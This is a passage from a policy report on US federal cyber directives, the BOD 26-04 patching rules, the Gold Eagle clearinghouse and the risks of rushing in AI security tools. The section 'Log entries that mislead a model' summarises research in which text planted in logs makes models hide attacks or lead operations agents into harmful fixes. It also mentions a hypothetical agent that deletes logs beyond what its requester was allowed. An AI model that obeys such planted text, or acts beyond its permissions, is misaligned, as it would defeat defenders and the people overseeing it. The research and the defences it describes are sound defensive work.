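For each confirmed break-in, CISA could record the status of the weakness on the day the attacker used it. Publishing the totals, without naming agencies, would show which part of the system fails most often.

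| Status of the weakness at the time | Example | What a large share would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No directive covered it | The SolarWinds backdoor | Orders aim at the wrong weaknesses |
| Covered, with the deadline still ahead | The second GeoServer | Deadlines are too slow |
| Overdue | Possibly the web server in the red-team exercise | Agencies need money, staff or pressure |
| Recorded as fixed | The Cisco firewalls wrongly marked "patched" | Reports need independent checks |

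These totals would cover only the break-ins that someone found. To measure protection itself, CISA would need to run similar simulated attacks on many agencies and record how long each took to notice and respond. Inspectors general can also run these tests. Commerce Department OIG's *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS' Cybersecurity Incident Response Program* (2023) reported simulated attacks on the department's Office of the Secretary, whose security operations center had not properly configured its tools to detect them and then struggled to respond. Checking only that the tools were installed would have missed these problems.

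CISA can't equip about a hundred agencies with a new tool at once, so it could create a comparison group by choosing at random which of the ready agencies get the tool first. It could then test both the agencies that have the tool and those still waiting, and compare the results. The average wait would be no longer than under any other queue, though CISA would have to exempt agencies facing an urgent threat from the lottery.

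Even then, the sample would be small. Suppose testers break into 20 agencies, and 7 of the 10 with the tool notice within a month, compared with 2 of the 10 without it. If the tool were useless, a gap at least that large in its favor would occur by chance about 3.5 percent of the time. Twenty exercises could therefore reveal a very large benefit but would probably miss a modest one. An eight-month exercise like SILENTSHIELD would be too slow to repeat 20 times, so CISA would need a shorter version. Perhaps testers could plant a few harmless but suspicious programs and record when an analyst first acts on the alerts.

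## Whether defensive tools installed in a hurry add new ways in

Planting a harmless program on a network tests whether a new tool catches intruders, but not whether the tool has given them another way in. Security software is part of an agency's attack surface like any other software, and taking it over is usually more useful to an attacker. An endpoint product needs deep access to a computer to stop malware, and a network monitoring tool stores passwords for the equipment it covers. One management console may reach thousands of machines that install the supplier's updates automatically. Analysts also expect a security tool to read files and open connections all day, so they are slow to suspect it.

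DHS was concerned that a defensive tool could give intruders a way in when it ordered agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2017. Since then, intruders have entered through products that agencies bought to manage or protect their networks, and one such product crashed the computers it was installed to protect.

### A monitoring tool that carried an intruder

Many agencies used Orion, a SolarWinds product, to monitor their networks and manage the devices on them. GAO reported in 2022 that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service had hacked the software, and customers then installed a backdoor as part of an ordinary update. According to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, the company estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the compromised update. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft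 Exchange cybersecurity incidents* adds the company's estimate that the hackers exploited fewer than 100 of them. The hackers could choose the most valuable networks, and they chose federal agencies among others.

Industrial Cyber's *CISA instructs US agencies to turn off SolarWinds Orion products* reported that agencies had to treat every computer Orion monitored as compromised. For an agency that monitored its whole network with Orion, that meant nearly every computer it had. CISA also recommended rebuilding those computers and resetting every password that Orion used or stored.

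Haste played little part in the SolarWinds compromise. CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* covered Orion versions 2019.4 through 2020.2.1 HF1, so agencies still running older versions avoided the backdoor that came with the updates. Testing the updates first would probably not have helped, because Orion kept working normally. Limiting Orion's connections did help on networks where a firewall stopped the backdoor from contacting its operators.

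### A gateway that attackers broke into

Ivanti Connect Secure is a gateway that checks the identity of remote staff and connects them to the internal network. It therefore has to be reachable from the internet and able to reach internal systems. In January 2024, attackers were combining two flaws to run commands on these gateways without logging in. CISA issued an emergency directive on January 19, and on January 31 it ordered agencies to disconnect the products by the end of February 2.

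CISA used Ivanti gateways too. Between January 23 and 26, an intruder planted a hidden control program on the gateway in front of CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held security information about chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had stolen data, but warned the plants that someone might have seen their files. In March 2024 it confirmed that attackers had reached two of its systems through Ivanti products and that it had taken both offline. CISA must have known about the flaws, because it had published its own directive about them four days before the intrusion began.

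The Cisco firewalls that attackers exploited in 2025 were exposed in the same way. An AI tool that works inside the network and has no public login page would be harder to reach, unless staff left its web console open to the internet.

### An update that crashed its own customers

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, an EDR product, and CISA chose the company in 2021 to help protect civilian agencies' networks, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies affected by worldwide IT outage*. CrowdStrike updates Falcon by releasing new versions of the sensor, the software that runs on each computer, and by sending out small files that tell the sensor what suspicious behavior to look for. The files go out faster because they contain no program code.

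CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a miscount. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of file with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the earliest files accepted anything in the 21st field. On July 19 a new file required a specific value there. The program that checked files before release approved it, because that program was written to assume the sensor supplied 21 values. The sensor then tried to read a value that didn't exist, and because it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed.

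The update disrupted 8.5 million Windows systems, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Social Security Administration closed its field offices that Friday and planned to reopen them on Monday, according to Federal News Network's *Crowdstrike outage*. FedScoop found mostly mild effects at six or more other agencies. Some DHS employees couldn't log in to their desktop computers and worked from their phones. The Treasury kept making payments. CISA also saw criminals use the confusion to send phishing messages.

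The CrowdStrike outage shows a risk of the wide EDR coverage that OMB wanted. An agency that had put one supplier's sensor on 80 percent of its computers could have most of them crash in a morning. Neither an attacker nor CrowdStrike's AI models caused the outage, and the company describes the faulty files as separate from those models.

### Log entries that mislead a model

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have a weakness that firewalls lack. They receive their instructions and the material they are analyzing as the same kind of text, so they may follow instructions planted in that material. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Attackers can plant instructions in emails or support tickets. They can also plant them in logs without breaking in, because logs record what visitors type, including the user name in a failed sign-in.

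Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how well misleading text in security logs can manipulate an AI model that reads them. They wrote artificial logs and added misleading text only to the malicious entries. They then asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to classify the entries, summarize them or recommend a response. For each task, they tested four styles of misleading text against four levels of defense, with 120 malicious entries in each of the 48 combinations.

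Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless. False claims of authority did so 68 percent of the time when the model had no special defenses, and 15 percent of the time when it was told that log fields were untrusted data. The model was most vulnerable when writing summaries. Text that imitated the log's own formatting led it to leave out or play down the attack in 96 percent of cases, and in 38 percent even under the strictest defense. The model almost never labeled these attacks harmless outright, so a supervisor searching the summaries for that label would have found almost nothing.

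Averaged over all the styles and tasks, the attacks succeeded 26.6 percent of the time with no defense and 11.8 percent with the strictest one. The average overstates how well the defense works, because an attacker would avoid the styles that fail. But an intrusion usually leaves many log entries. If an attacker had a 68 percent chance of hiding each entry and the outcomes were independent, the chance of hiding all of ten entries would be only about 2 percent. The outcomes probably aren't independent, since a trick that fools a model once is likely to fool it again, but an attacker would still have trouble hiding everything.

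The danger grows when the model can act. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, describes attacks on AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through other software. These agents diagnose faults in computer systems and propose or carry out repairs. Without inside access, the attackers caused errors on a public website so that the error records contained a believable false explanation and a harmful "fix", such as going back to an old version of a program with a known flaw.

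The researchers ran 180 trials across three applications, and on average 90 percent of the attacks succeeded. Another AI model judged whether each attack succeeded, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand. Ordinary prompt injections failed every time in the setup that had been easiest to attack, and the agent often recognized them as hostile. The false explanations worked because the agent adopted them as its own diagnosis. It sometimes added accurate details about the system, which would make the bad advice more convincing to a person reviewing it.

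Pasquini and colleagues also built a defense that removes text supplied by outsiders from the records before the agent reads them. It blocked the attacks without making the agent worse at its job, since repairing a fault rarely depends on what a visitor typed. The defense would probably work less well in security, where analysts often need the visitor's text, such as a malicious web request, to recognize an attack.

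Both experiments used older OpenAI models, and the attacks on IT agents succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 (84 percent) than against GPT-4o (96 percent). Current models may well resist these attacks better. But a supplier whose security product reads millions of alerts has a reason to run it on a small, cheap model, and an agency may not know which model its supplier uses.

### Permissions, leaks and wrong calls

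A misled model can do only what its permissions allow. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with CISA and four other agencies, describes a hypothetical agent that installs patches and can change any file. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which that person could not have deleted directly.

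One remedy is to stop the agent from writing its own commands. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a design in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions, and ordinary software checks the details and builds the command. A deceived model could still choose the wrong action, such as disconnecting a healthy payroll server, but it couldn't take one that isn't on the list. The paper also describes a risk that exists even if no one deceives the model. Logs often contain passwords, internal addresses and personal data, and an agency that sends them to a model on an outside company's servers gives that company a copy.

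Models also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared ways of using a model to sort security alerts. The best of five existing approaches dismissed 40.4 percent of the attacks as harmless, while a redesigned procedure with access to the same evidence missed 3.1 percent, at about 11 cents per alert. How an agency sets up the model can therefore greatly affect how many attacks it misses. But the reported rates imply that the test included about 225 attacks, and 220 of them were two kinds of noisy website scanning, so the result is weak evidence of how well the procedure would catch a patient intruder.

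When the improved design called an alert an attack, it was right about 95 percent of the time. That may not be accurate enough for automatic responses, because real attacks are rare. In a 300-alert sample used for further experiments, 18 percent of the alerts were attacks. If the main test had a similar mix, the design wrongly flagged about 1.2 percent of harmless alerts. At that error rate, if one alert in a thousand at a real agency were an attack, about 12 of every 13 machines the tool disconnected would not have been attacked.

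*APTInvestBench* (2026) tested eleven models on investigating intrusions by patient, skilled attackers. On average, the models retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3 percent of the attack steps for which the logs held enough, but their reports cited enough for only 25 percent. When the models got only records from individual computers instead of the full set of logs, the share with enough cited evidence fell by just 1.6 points. However, the reports no longer cited enough evidence for 35.5 percent of the steps they had previously documented, even though that evidence was still available. Newly documented steps offset most of these losses. For example, a model might document 25 steps out of 100, then lose 9 of them and gain 7 others. An agency that looked only at the total would think the tool had hardly changed.

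Suppliers can also replace the model behind a product, and old test results may not apply to the new one. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from the findings of earlier prompt injection studies. It predicted that blunt commands would work 92 percent of the time on an undefended classifier, but none worked on the real model. That was an improvement, but an agency relying on the old studies would have focused on the wrong attack.

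### What CISA and its partners advise

CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on AI agents on May 1, a month before Executive Order 14409. The six agencies that wrote it recommend that organizations never give agents "broad or unrestricted access". Agents should start with few powers and gain more in phases, and organizations should be able to return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. The agencies also recommend that people approve high-stakes actions and that organizations record which tools an agent uses in logs the agent cannot alter.

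The strictest recommendation is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Hunting intruders on a federal network doesn't fit that description, because an agent would have to read sensitive logs and, if it could respond, could disconnect a server that people depend on. An agency that followed the advice closely could let an agent group duplicate alerts from an unimportant system, but probably not act on them. The order allows this, since tools that only find flaws or sort alerts also count.

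By October, NIST, CISA and the NSA had published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents with rogue AI agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

### What a short deadline squeezes out

The Orion and Ivanti break-ins show the risk of the tools themselves, because an agency could have taken a year to choose either one and still had the same break-in. The added risk of hurrying is that the agency skips safeguards that would have limited the damage.

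| Safeguard | What it limits | Evidence about speed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Crashes and wrong judgments | CrowdStrike stress-tested a sample file of each new type, not every file that followed |
| Limited permissions | Damage from a tool that an attacker has misled or taken over | None that measures the effect of a deadline |
| Staged rollout | How many machines one bad update reaches | CrowdStrike's fast files went out without it |
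| Logging the tool's own actions | Time needed to learn what the tool did | Most large civilian agencies missed OMB's logging deadlines even with two years |

CrowdStrike comes closest to a direct comparison, because it sent out updates through both a slow channel and a fast one. Sensor releases go through the slow channel, which includes Microsoft's certification tests. The miscount was in a sensor release, so the slow channel's checks missed it too. The hidden fault caused a worldwide outage when the fast channel sent the triggering file to all customers at once. CrowdStrike has since begun testing every file, releasing files in stages and letting customers choose when to receive them.

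Installing updates in stages takes little time. Suppose an agency with 10,000 computers sends each update to 100 of them, waits a day, sends it to 1,000 more, and waits another day. An update like CrowdStrike's would crash 100 computers, and staging would delay a good update by two days. A 30-day deadline leaves room for that. Deciding what an AI agent may access or change, and testing it against people who try to deceive it, take longer and are easier to put off. A pilot wouldn't show whether the agent is vulnerable to prompt injection if nobody attacked it.

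Evidence from government orders is less direct. Agencies did too little to check their work under the one-day deadline for Cisco firewalls, and CISA consulted NIST too little when it rushed its own directives. Neither case involved installing a new defensive tool, but a rushed AI directive would put similar pressure on the same offices.

Agencies also skip safeguards when they aren't rushed. GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) notes that they do not always adequately address problems found in testing before they deploy a system. In 2020, none of the 23 agencies GAO reviewed had fully adopted its recommended practices for managing supply chain risks. For such agencies, a longer deadline might not make the tool any safer. Safeguards can also slow an urgent response, as the change control board did during the GeoServer break-in.

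CISA can order agencies to slow down. After the SolarWinds attack, its emergency directive barred them from using new patches to reinstall Orion until CISA had issued more guidance.

### What it costs to wait

Attacks are already happening while agencies are still running their tests. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated November 30, 2026, reported "numerous" incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state governments and critical infrastructure. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

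A flawed tool can be better than none. If its performance in the scanning test carried over, a model that dismissed 40 percent of attacks would have had a 60 percent chance of bringing the GeoServer agency's unread alert to someone's attention. That favors installing such a tool quickly, as long as it adds to analysts' review of alerts without replacing any of it. If the tool can close alerts, or if analysts stop looking at the ones it ranks low, an attacker who fools it may be less likely to be caught than before. An agency in a hurry could therefore start with a tool that ranks alerts but can't close them or change anything on the network. The agency would still have to protect the logs that the tool reads.

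The argument for speed is stronger for ordinary security work than for AI tools. CISA noted that attackers' agents use the same techniques and target the same flaws as before, only faster and against more organizations. It urged agencies to patch promptly, take systems off the internet, require phishing-resistant logins, restrict permissions and divide up their networks. It also told them to watch for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools, but it did not recommend installing any AI tools.

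CISA recommends that each agency name, in advance, the people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident, which lets agencies act quickly without skipping the tests. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) also highlights this advance authorization. Before an incident, staff could decide that they may disconnect a particular web server, then try it and see what breaks. After testing a short list of actions this way, an agency could consider letting an AI tool take the least disruptive ones by itself.

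## What has been done under the 2026 order so far

By early December 2026, two parts of section 2 of Executive Order 14409 had produced clear public results. CISA issued a patching directive, BOD 26-04, on June 10, eight days after the President signed the order and three weeks before the deadline. The administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, on July 14, twelve days after its deadline. It is harder to establish what officials have done under the other clauses, partly because the order doesn't require them to publish anything.

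The last column of this table separates activity, such as a launch, from evidence that agencies are better protected.

| Clause | Due in 2026 | Result by early December | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) and 2(b): defend national security and War Department systems | July 2 | Unconfirmed | None to judge |
| 2(c), first part: speed up the defense of civilian systems | July 2 | BOD 26-04, issued June 10 | Activity; agencies have until December 7 to meet its time limits |
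| 2(c), other parts: AI-enabled tools and access to them | July 2 | Unconfirmed; BOD 26-04 is about patching | None to judge |
| 2(d): form a clearinghouse | July 2 | Gold Eagle, announced July 14 | Activity; the launch announcement gave no count of flaws fixed |
| 2(e): look for grant money | July 2 | Unconfirmed; OMB could do this internally | None to judge |
| 2(f): widen hiring routes | August 1 | Unconfirmed | None to judge |

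### Deadlines that depend on four questions

BOD 22-01 gave agencies two weeks by default to fix a recent flaw that CISA had listed as exploited. Under the new directive, the time allowed depends on four questions, which CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out:

- **Exposure.** Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network?
- **KEV status.** Has CISA put the flaw in its catalog of exploited flaws?
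- **Automation.** Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- **Impact.** Does the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

These give 16 combinations. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the time limit for each. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws. In the table, "check" means the agency must also look for signs that an intruder has already got in.

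| Flaw and machine | Hard to automate, partial control | Hard to automate, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, internal | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, public | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, internal | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| In KEV, public | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

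CISA hopes that the long deadlines will free staff to meet the short ones. It analyzed one large agency and found that 1 percent of its flaws had to be fixed within three days, while 60 percent could wait for the next scheduled upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. If that agency had 50,000 open flaws, it would have to fix 500 within three days and could leave 30,000 until the next upgrade, which might be years away.

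Tod Beardsley, who once ran CISA's KEV section, said on LinkedIn that three-day deadlines would probably be frequent, and he doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them yet. The wider trend also gives some reason for doubt. CISA officials quoted by CyberScoop cited a Verizon report in which organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and took a median of 43 days. Not all of those organizations were federal, and most were under no order to fix the flaws.

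Under the deferrals, a flaw that gives total control of an internal machine can wait for the next upgrade if CISA hasn't listed it and attackers can't easily automate its use. This is sensible while attackers are outside the network, but once they are inside, as they were for months in CISA's red-team exercise, they have time to exploit the flaw by hand.

On the other hand, the new rule could have prevented the GeoServer break-ins of 2024. CISA didn't list that flaw until after attackers had reached the first server, but BOD 26-04 can also treat unlisted flaws as urgent. This one let outsiders run commands without a password, so it would probably have been classed as "not in KEV, public, automatable, total control", which gives agencies three days to patch. The flaw became public on June 30, so the deadline would have been July 3, eight days before the first break-in. Preventing the break-ins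 would have required CISA to rate the flaw immediately and the agency to meet the deadline.

CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every catalogued flaw, but each agency answers the exposure question for its own machines. If the agency had wrongly recorded its GeoServer machine as internal, the deadline would have been 60 days instead of 3.

CISA's scans could catch that kind of mistake. The directive requires agencies to let CISA scan them and to confirm their lists of public addresses and domain names every quarter. But *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), a guide from the security advisory firm IANS, reports that many civilian agencies have blocked the addresses CISA scans from. It also warns that the dashboard CISA uses to track agencies' repairs is only useful if agencies keep it up to date. If both points are right, CISA has weaker evidence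 than its directive assumes, even about the public machines it has always been best able to check.

In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein called the directive's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also pointed out that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are using but CISA hasn't yet listed. The Cisco firewall flaws of 2025 were in both groups when the attacks began.

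Agencies had to revise their patching policies at once and their routine processes within 60 days. They had 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to start meeting the time limits. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government use, gave cloud providers the same date to adopt matching rules (FedRAMP, 2026). In early December, it was therefore too soon to know how well agencies would comply.

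### Checking for an intruder before patching

The required check, which CISA calls "forensic triage", is the clearest improvement on earlier directives. It responds to what happened with the Cisco firewalls, where agencies installed the fixed software on at least one device and left the intruder's malware in place. CISA's guidance suggests a schedule that starts when CISA adds a flaw to the catalog. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, summarizes it:

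1. **Within 2 hours,** work out whether the check applies, call in the response team, and set up a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the affected network.
2. **From 2 to 24 hours,** copy whatever would vanish if the machine lost power, then install the patch.
3. **From 6 to 24 hours,** start to isolate the affected systems without destroying evidence.
4. **From 24 to 48 hours,** look for stolen data, unauthorized access and movement to other machines.
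5. **From 48 to 72 hours,** write a report with a timeline and recommended next steps.

Step 2 puts copying before patching because an update can restart the machine and erase its memory. The hours are recommendations, but the check is compulsory for the three combinations marked in the table. This requirement doesn't apply to flaws that CISA hasn't listed. Under the new rule, the GeoServer agency would have had three days to patch its first server but no duty to look for intruders until CISA listed the flaw.

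The check also takes more skill than patching, because a system administrator can install an update, but reading a copy of a server's memory takes a specialist. When CISA lists a flaw in a common product, many agencies will need such specialists in the same three days.

### How far BOD 26-04 carries out the order

CISA told reporters that the directive reflected the priorities in the President's order, CyberScoop reported. But CISA's emailed announcement to subscribers doesn't mention the order, and the directive's legal authority comes from FISMA. CISA had also discussed the shorter time limits with several agencies before it issued the directive. Given the usual steps for a directive, work on it probably began well before June 2. The order may have sped up the release or changed the wording, but CISA would likely have issued something similar without it.

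The directive still fits the first part of clause 2(c), which calls for faster defense of civilian systems. It treats AI only as a threat that may shorten the time attackers need to exploit a newly published flaw. None of the key actions in CISA's announcement involves installing an AI tool.

It is unconfirmed whether CISA has issued a later directive on AI-enabled tools. Its November 30 alert about attackers' use of AI agents recommended ordinary security work, which weakly suggests that it hasn't. The order also allows "other guidance as appropriate", so CISA could satisfy the clause without a directive, for example by expanding a service that agencies can choose to use.

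The best-documented use of a frontier model under the order is in Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that a senior official said the clearinghouse would use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos to hunt for flaws. That gives one central team a model, but it doesn't show that an ordinary agency, let alone a rural hospital, can use one on its own systems. Access can also be interrupted. In June, the month of the order, the administration made Anthropic take Mythos and another model offline over security worries, then relaxed the restriction a few weeks later.

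### Gold Eagle

White House (2026) described Gold Eagle as a way to find and patch flaws at a speed "never seen before". It is part of the Treasury, with support from the War Department, DHS and CISA, and takes in open-source software groups and infrastructure companies. The work has several stages, which officials explained to The Record:

1. **Intake.** Participants report flaws through a platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped to build.
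2. **Coordination.** Staff make sure that two teams aren't scanning for or fixing the same flaw.
3. **Validation.** They confirm that each flaw is real.
4. **Repair.** Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent and fix them.
5. **Distribution.** The clearinghouse passes the information to organizations that need it.

When Gold Eagle launched, it was already receiving and validating flaws, but its administrators were still working on distribution. Distribution is delicate because a leaked list of unpatched flaws would be very useful to attackers.

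The White House announcement included no figures for flaws received, confirmed or patched, and the administration doesn't appear to have published any since. Even large figures wouldn't by themselves show that agencies are safer. Suppose Gold Eagle receives 1,000 reports in a month, of which 400 are duplicates and 300 are false alarms. Filtering those out saves engineers a good deal of work and leaves 300 real flaws. If software makers then release patches for 200 of them, an agency is no safer until its staff install those patches, and in the meantime attackers can study each patch to learn where the flaw was. A clearinghouse that works well will therefore add to the agencies' patching load, and its benefit to them depends on how well BOD 26-04 works.

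Gold Eagle also depends on companies that don't have to take part. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, said industry participation may be one of the program's biggest challenges, in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. In Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank that reports a flaw in its own systems could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Gold Eagle also relies on a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, which was due to expire in September 2026. A senior official told reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed.

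Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that outside experts thought the government's launch promises were overblown but that the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. That benefit seems reasonable to expect, because ranking flaws helps an agency that can't fix everything at once, and it doesn't require any company to reveal its own weaknesses.

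### Three days to patch PHP

In October 2026 CISA gave agencies an early trial of a three-day deadline. On October 21, it urged everyone to patch two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large majority of websites. The flaws let an outsider run commands without logging in. According to *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (Hale, 2026), they affected every PHP installation that serves web requests, and CISA had not yet seen anyone exploit them.

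Greig (2026) reported in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that CISA added the flaws to its catalog on the evening of Monday, October 26, and ordered civilian agencies to fix them by Thursday. That gave agencies three days from the listing and eight from CISA's first warning.

The flaws show how the matrix works. An outsider can run commands, so the impact is presumably total, and attackers can presumably automate the attack. The time limit would then depend on exposure and on the listing:

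| Where PHP runs | Before the October 26 listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 3 days | 3 days and check |
| Internal server | 60 days | 3 days and check |

The listing cut the limit for internal servers from two months to three days, but added only the check for public websites. Agencies didn't have to meet the limits in the left-hand column until December 7, however, so in October an agency could leave a public website unpatched until CISA listed the flaws. An agency following the suggested schedule would have had to start the check within two hours, on Monday night.

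There seem to be no public figures for how many agencies met the Thursday deadline, and Greig noted that it was unclear how many federal systems use PHP. The nearest substitute is a worldwide count by Censys, a company that scans the internet. It found that more than 10 million of 42 million internet-facing PHP services, about a quarter, had the patch within a week. Federal agencies probably did better, since they usually fix listed flaws faster than organizations that CISA can't order to do so. CISA could presumably count federal websites in a similar way, because they are also visible from outside.

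Some agencies may have had to do more than install an update. PHP's maintainers released fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but Greig reported experts' fears that millions of sites run very old versions that probably can't be updated. An agency with such a site would have to rebuild it or take it offline, as CISA advised. The same problem made the 2016 firewall order run two years late, and agencies are even less likely to finish in three days than they were in the 45 days allowed then.

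It is also unclear whether the deadline stopped any attacks. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported on October 27 that attacks had succeeded. On the same day, Greig found thousands of failed attempts but no confirmed success, and noted that two security companies had announced successful attacks and then retracted the claims. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) called the extent of successful attacks unclear. Part of the confusion comes from CISA's rule for listing a flaw, which counts attempted as well as successful exploitation. If few attacks succeeded that week, an agency could have avoided harm whether or not it met the deadline.

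### A smaller CISA

CISA has carried out its part of the order with far fewer people than it had two years ago. More than a thousand staff have left, including experts in AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, puts the cut at a third, which matches that figure if CISA began with a little over 3,000 people. It also reported that the administration had forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials. CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since President Trump took office, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, has insisted the agency is ready to carry out the order.

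The administration has also given much of the AI work to groups other than CISA. Two sources told Axios that, before the order, CISA had a secondary role in responding to the hacking threat from models like Mythos (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). The Treasury runs Gold Eagle. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was absent from the public plans for the task force, which the White House set up in the fall. Experts told Geller that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA remains responsible for clause 2(c), the part of the order that matters most to civilian agencies.

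*CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (IANS, 2026) quotes Lisa Perdelwitz, an adviser at IANS, who questioned whether CISA had enough capacity left to build programs that are "operationally effective rather than simply administratively complete". CISA's work since June is consistent with that concern but doesn't prove it. The agency issued its directive early, listed the PHP flaws and set a deadline for them, and published an alert on AI-driven attacks. A fairly small team can do all of that, but checking what a hundred agencies have done takes many more people, and CISA was already short of them in 2020. BOD 26-04 adds to that job by requiring CISA to rate every new flaw and compare agencies' lists of public machines with what its scanners find. CISA will probably also have to help agencies that discover an intruder during the three-day check.

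Automated scans and reports could make up for some of the missing staff, but they work best on public systems. If an agency blocked CISA's scanners, someone at CISA would still need to call and ask why.

### Breaches since the order

In late November, an intruder got into some systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that tracks money laundering, and the bureau took some of its systems offline. The CIA and the FBI had also suffered recent breaches, according to *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026). These breaches are outcomes, unlike the launches and directives, but they are weak evidence of whether the order works, because the new time limits weren't yet binding, CISA's directives don't cover every CIA system, and Bracken did not report how the intruders got in. A few known breaches also can't show whether the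 total is rising or falling.

On December 1, officials from four financial regulators told a House committee that they were watching for attacks. The Comptroller of the Currency described hiring a new security chief and looking critically at his agency's public websites. The chairman of the National Credit Union Administration said that its cyber audits had "gone well". All of this is reported compliance. In Bracken's account, none of the four officials credited the order with giving their agency an AI tool.

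Nextgov reported in October that the FBI had removed an Accenture contractor after a missed security patch led to a breach. BOD 26-04 applies to contractors only if their contracts require it, so it directed agencies to review those contracts.

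## Whether the earlier record carries over to AI defenses

The directives and launches of 2026 are too recent to judge by results, so a forecast about AI defenses has to start from how agencies handled earlier orders. The pessimistic argument has four steps:

1. Agencies missed most of their deadlines for building lasting security capabilities.
2. Adopting AI defenses means building a lasting capability.
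3. Much of that capability works inside agency networks, where outsiders can't easily check it.
4. Agencies will therefore report that they have adopted AI defenses before those defenses protect them.

The steps above don't fully support the conclusion, because an agency can be late and admit it. GAO's 2023 audit of event logging, *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements*, used questionnaires that agencies filled in, and 17 of 23 were still at the lowest tier. Premature reports of success seem to come from requirements that an agency can meet with a plan, a purchase or a ticked box. The argument therefore depends on what OMB and CISA count as adoption.

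### How late agencies were

This table gives one on-time figure for each of the main orders.

| Order | What counts as on time | Unit | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOD 15-01, critical flaws | Closed within 30 days, 2015–2019 | Flaws | 69% (about 2,500 of 3,600) |
| BOD 16-02, firewalls | Agency reported finishing within 45 days | Sampled agencies | 42% (5 of 12) |
| BOD 17-01, Kaspersky | Agency reported its search results by the deadline | Sampled agencies | 100% (12 of 12) |
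| BOD 18-01, web and email | Every requirement met on every domain by the last deadline | Agencies | 7% (6 of 83) |
| BOD 18-02, high value assets | Fixed within 30 days | Weaknesses | 18% (36 of 196) |
| M-21-31, event logging | Top tier by August 2023 | Agencies | 13% (3 of 23) |
| OMB's EDR target | 80% coverage reported by August 2023, a month early | Agencies | 70% (16 of 23) |
| OMB's device inventory | All three requirements met, two years after the deadline | Agencies | 32% (7 of 22) |

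The last column isn't a sound basis for ranking the orders because the units differ. BOD 18-01 has a rate of 7 percent when counted by whole agency, but by May 2019 agencies had met each of its requirements on at least 83 percent of their domains.

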